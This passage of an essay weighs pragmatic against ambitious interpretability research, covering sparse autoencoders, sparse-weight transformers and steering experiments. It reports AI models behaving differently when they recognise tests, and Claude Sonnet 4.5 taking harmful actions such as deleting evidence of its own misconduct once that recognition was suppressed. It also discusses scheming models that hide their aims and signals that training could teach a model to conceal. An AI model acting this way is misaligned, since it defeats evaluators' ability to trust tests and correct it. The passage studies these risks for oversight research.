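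The argument about size fails for the trained adder, which has a short account even though learning its method took a far larger network. Some networks may need their extra parameters more for learning a method than for carrying it out. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, but a track record has the same weakness, because testers seldom come across rare cases.

The comparison with the weather also supports seeking an analytical account. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they use equations that relate pressure, wind and temperature, and these equations are an analytical model of the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly recommend representation engineering for networks, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many units and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. So their objection is mainly to starting from single units and circuits, and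 would not apply to a higher-level account.

The record covers particular methods and stops in May 2025. Three months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast, although interpretability researchers were used to scepticism and even dismissal. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not discuss successes such as the account of the trained adder, though they could fairly answer that the network had no practical use.

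### Why the DeepMind team changed course

Some of the people who did this work share the disappointment. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the trained adder, also leads the DeepMind team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had stopped pursuing ambitious interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks completely or nearly so. It now practises pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever partial understanding is enough to solve a chosen practical problem.

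The team gives several reasons. Recent models do things that urgently need explaining, such as deceiving people or behaving differently when tested. They also write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and use other software, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what produces their behaviour. Complete explanations still seem far out of reach. One obstacle is self-repair. When an experimenter removes part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment does not reveal what the removed part normally does.

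The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a further reason. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations x of the first as a sum

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + error

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, which ideally stands for one concept. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and training keeps almost all of these strengths at zero. If the method worked perfectly, a researcher could read any state of a network as a short list of concepts.

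The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how small the error was for a given number of active features. The error shrank, but nobody could say how small it had to be for the method to be useful. Larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The team learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. For instance, its prediction that a classifier built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar inputs turned out to be mostly false. The features were also little help in removing chosen information from models. They were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals that mark whether the model can recall facts about a person or place. Strengthening or weakening these signals could make a model invent facts or decline to answer easy questions.

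The team concluded that researchers should choose a proxy task, a practical test on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and try the simplest methods first. This seems a fair lesson from 2024, but the results are evidence against only one tool of the ambitious programme, sparse autoencoders. These describe what activations represent, not how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. The team also says the autoencoders' error is too large for them to count as reverse-engineering.

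### What behaviour cannot settle

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and gave two reasons to want full understanding.

One reason to seek an analytical account is that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside. A model that shares its makers' aims might pass all the same tests as a scheming model, which hides its own aims until it can act on them. The two would differ inside, so an investigator who understood the mechanism could tell which one she had. Gao compares finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time and guessing what went wrong with using a debugger to inspect everything as the program runs. People who switch to the debugger often find that they had been making several false assumptions.

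The other reason to seek an analytical account is that future AI systems will probably differ from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works can tell which changes are likely to break it. Without that knowledge, they would find out only when the method fails.

The pragmatic reply to the first reason is that an investigator may need only one fact about the inside of a network, and can look for it without explaining the rest. The DeepMind team adds that internal evidence can also mislead, and no longer considers it inherently more rigorous. Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations in tiny networks, which supports that caution. But their finding also shows that relying on one internal fact is risky, because that fact may fit several mechanisms.

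The team responds to the second reason by arguing that much of what interpretability researchers learn does not carry over to new systems either. The trained adder's five frequencies did not carry over to similar networks, but the idea of placing numbers on circles did, even to a language model.

### The engineers who could not add

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that understanding should come first, in a parable called *Artificial Addition*. It imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Experts have typed a huge table of sums into their calculators by hand, covering numbers up to 100. A calculator gives an out-of-range error for 200 plus 200, and philosophers conclude that machines only simulate addition.

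The experts propose many remedies. Some want to enter more sums, or to have a machine learn them by looking at apples or reading the Web. Others want to copy evolution, scan a brain or wait for faster computers. One suggests training a neural network, which would do arithmetic without its makers ever understanding how. None of them tries to find out what addition is. Yudkowsky concludes that people should be wary of beliefs they could not have worked out for themselves, and that when their real problem is ignorance, they should not look for clever ways around it.

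Yudkowsky's parable explains well why nobody would want to keep extending a table. But two of the proposals he mocked turned out to be good engineering. A network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the sums before anyone knew its method, and language models have learned ordinary addition from text. These results contradict his claim that the ways around ignorance never work.

The remaining argument for seeking an analytical account is about safety. One reader commented under the parable that building AI is like William Tell's shot at the apple on his son's head, where a near miss could be worse than not shooting. Trial and error can produce a machine that works, but it is a bad method when an error could be a disaster. Yudkowsky's calculators show when a sum is out of range, but a trained network usually gives an answer anyway, so its users need some other way to know when it stops being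 reliable.

### A test that the model recognised

The DeepMind team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that seemed to work. Before releasing it in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios, each of which gave it an opportunity to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never did, but more than 80% of its answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

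Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model, describes how its researchers investigated whether the remarks and the good behaviour were connected. They looked for patterns in the activations that might represent the recognition of a test. Four patterns came from pairs of short texts. For example, the researchers ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and took the difference:

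v = (activations after "fictional") − (activations after "real")

Ten more patterns were features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers then pushed the model's activations away from one pattern at a time, at every position in the text:

x ← x − αv

They set the strength α by trial and error, so that the change had a clear effect without making the model write nonsense. All 14 patterns reduced the number of remarks about tests. The effect on harmful actions varied:

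| Model | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with any of ten random features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with most of the test-related patterns suppressed | 0% to 5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with the most effective patterns suppressed | 8% to 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, unchanged | about 11% |

The random features are an important control because they make it less likely that any strong disturbance would have produced harmful actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports the result as a misalignment rate of roughly 8% that the first tests had concealed. This is too definite, because the figure is the highest of 14 results and some of it may be luck. If the true rate were 4% for every pattern, the highest of 14 independent results would reach 8% about half the time. The effect also depended on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging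 research, suppression raised the rate from zero to only a few per cent, and in a set about financial crimes the rate stayed at zero.

People who said that Sonnet 4.5 "worked" could have meant that it passed the tests or that it would behave well in use. The 0% figure establishes only that it passed the tests. Anthropic also states that the 100 scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so the perfect score is partly like the adder's early success on its training pairs. The other difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Drug trials face a milder version of this problem, since patients who know what they are taking may report different results. Researchers therefore keep patients from knowing, and suppressing the model's recognition of tests was an attempt to do the same.

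The case is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on a track record alone, because the model could distinguish the situations that produced the record from real ones. It also supports the pragmatic programme in one respect, because Anthropic's researchers learned before the release not to take the 0% figure at face value, even though they had only a rough idea of what the patterns represented.

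The team's own work gives less support to its advice about methods. The team stresses that a simple pair of sentences did as well as sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on the latter. But in longer simulated conversations, one of the two most effective patterns was an autoencoder feature that responds to fake or suspicious content. Features of this kind had also grown stronger during training, which was one reason the researchers decided to investigate. The work also began with a question rather than a proxy task. The team says somebody wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards treating a scenario as real.

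The remaining uncertainty favours Gao. The suppression may have removed only the recognition of a test, in which case the result indicates how the model would act if it took the situation to be real. Or the patterns may also have contained something that supports ethical behaviour, and removing it caused harmful behaviour that would never occur in use. Both the DeepMind team and Anthropic raise this second possibility and doubt it, Anthropic partly because the sentence pairs are unrelated to good or bad conduct, but neither can rule it out. If researchers knew how recognising a test leads the model to refuse, they could change that one variable and leave the rest alone, as in an interchange intervention. Their partial understanding was enough to cast doubt on the 0%, but not to establish the correct figure.

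### Methods that stop working

Gao predicts that many pragmatic methods will eventually break, and later models give some reason to agree. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that when Anthropic repeated the experiment on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, suppression again reduced the remarks about tests but had little effect on harmful behaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios like those in the tests, and Hua guesses that the new model's good behaviour depended less on thinking it was being tested. That would be good news, but the result would look the same if suppression had removed the remarks while the model still recognised the tests without saying so. A reader raised a similar worry in reply to Hua.

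Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. But if the trend continues, records from tests will become less informative, and evaluators will depend more on methods like suppression.

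Reading a model's written reasoning worked well in the shutdown case, but it has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the text reflects what drives the model's actions. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no usable test of this, because earlier tests relied on misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly show. Its researchers still expected the reasoning to be reasonably faithful.

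Using what one finds inside a model can also be dangerous. Suppose developers detect bad intentions from an internal signal and then train the model until the signal disappears. The training may remove the intentions, or it may teach the model to have them without producing the signal. One comment under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be, and that fuller understanding might ease the limit by letting people correct the cause. The commenter says only that a deeper account may be harder to fool, which is untested because nobody has had such an account yet.

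### Networks trained to be readable

Gao's evidence that ambitious interpretability is making progress comes from networks trained to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each update. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to trace.

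They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network must choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. To count as doing the task, a circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the network's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

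One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections. One early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over the whole text, so the signal for depth is roughly

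depth signal = (number of opening brackets) / (number of symbols so far)

A second head outputs two closing brackets if the signal, the share of symbols that are opening brackets, is above a threshold. In a text of 10 symbols, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a nested list of 40 symbols, two opening brackets give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense networks of similar ability.

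This is the best evidence for Gao's claim that people who know why a method works can say when it will fail. A tester could have found the fault by trying longer lists, but would have had to guess that length mattered, whereas the circuit implies it. The prediction was also about the whole network's behaviour, so it did not depend on any disputed score for explanations.

Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day. Sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and they become difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the largest models.

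Explaining a sparse network also does not yet explain the dense network that people actually use. If the two networks only gave the same outputs, the sparse one would be a mimicking model of the dense one. Gao and colleagues try to avoid this by training "bridges" that translate between the two networks' activations at every layer. They run part of the computation in one network and the rest in the other, and train the sparse network until these mixed runs give the dense network's answers. This pushes the pair towards the condition h(g(x)) = f(h(x)), with the bridge as h. They describe the results as preliminary.

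Two 2026 papers add to the evidence for sparse networks, but these limits remain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such networks can be explained individually, which is not true of dense networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looks for circuits in a network that writes children's stories. In one example, the network continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". For 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 units were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the network's performance, and the median was 12. But each circuit explains the network's response to only one sentence, which is much less than explaining an ability.

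### How much counts as full understanding

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. He proposes to measure progress with increasingly strict tests of whether explanations are faithful, but concedes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests he and others can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests. The one used in the work on sparse networks, for instance, is weaker than causal scrubbing. Gao finds the zeros encouraging because they leave plenty of room for improvement. He compares this with AI capabilities, which have advanced quickly although nobody can define general intelligence exactly.

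A test on which every method scores zero cannot show which is better, while weaker tests can rank methods but may be passed by wrong explanations. Gao thinks the field should reward rigour more, because a stricter test tends to make a real advance look no more impressive than earlier work. One clear gain is in the size of the circuits. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects contained more than two dozen attention heads, while the new circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen units and attention channels.

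A commenter under his post denies that the goal is attainable. The commenter argues that if full understanding means being able to answer any question about a network, a person would have to hold an enormous amount of detail, because the network has absorbed so much detail from the world. Even with plenty of time for each question, she could be certain of an answer only by showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. She could settle for answers that are very probably right, but self-repair makes even this hard, and so do attention heads that work against the network's final answer. The commenter then asks why anyone who settles for such answers should call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

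The argument is a strong reason not to be certain that full understanding is possible. ARC could not fully explain a network of 432 parameters, which suggests that even small networks contain enough hidden interactions to make full explanation difficult. The argument is weaker against the programme Gao describes, since he says himself that full understanding may be impossible and that the attempt is a bet that could bring large benefits. Researchers can aim for explanations that leave out less and less without expecting one that leaves out nothing. The commenter also wants most of this research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different AI systems. The commenter's main objection is to presenting a probably impossible goal as a plan.

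### Judging progress

The two programmes are closer than their names suggest, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not argue for abandoning it. They disagree mainly about what should count as progress. Gao wants explanations that pass stricter tests of faithfulness, while the DeepMind team wants every approach to be shown to work on practical tasks.

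Critics of the pragmatic standard point out that people can solve a task without learning how the network works, and that a discovery about the network may not solve any task. If research is judged only by task performance, work that looks inside networks must compete with simpler methods that don't, and it may lose funding even when it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. For example, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

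The team accepts part of this. Its members agree that curiosity should drive some of the field's research, but disagree about how much. They also reply that a task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A task can also test a single prediction. For example, if one pattern of activations is responsible for a model's refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. This answers the complaint that practical tasks measure only performance, as long as researchers choose tasks like these.

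The prediction about long lists of brackets meets both standards, since it came from a faithful account and was correct about behaviour. But the DeepMind team would hesitate to recommend the setting, because it considers toy models, and even GPT-2 small, too artificial to start with. What researchers find there may be a quirk that larger models lack. Gao hopes to make a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of 2018, and to use the lessons from it to tackle GPT-2. The evidence so far is mixed on whether such findings carry over. The fault with long lists also appeared in dense networks, and the circles found in the small adders also appeared in Llama. But the Chinchilla circuit worked less well after only a small change to the format of its own task.
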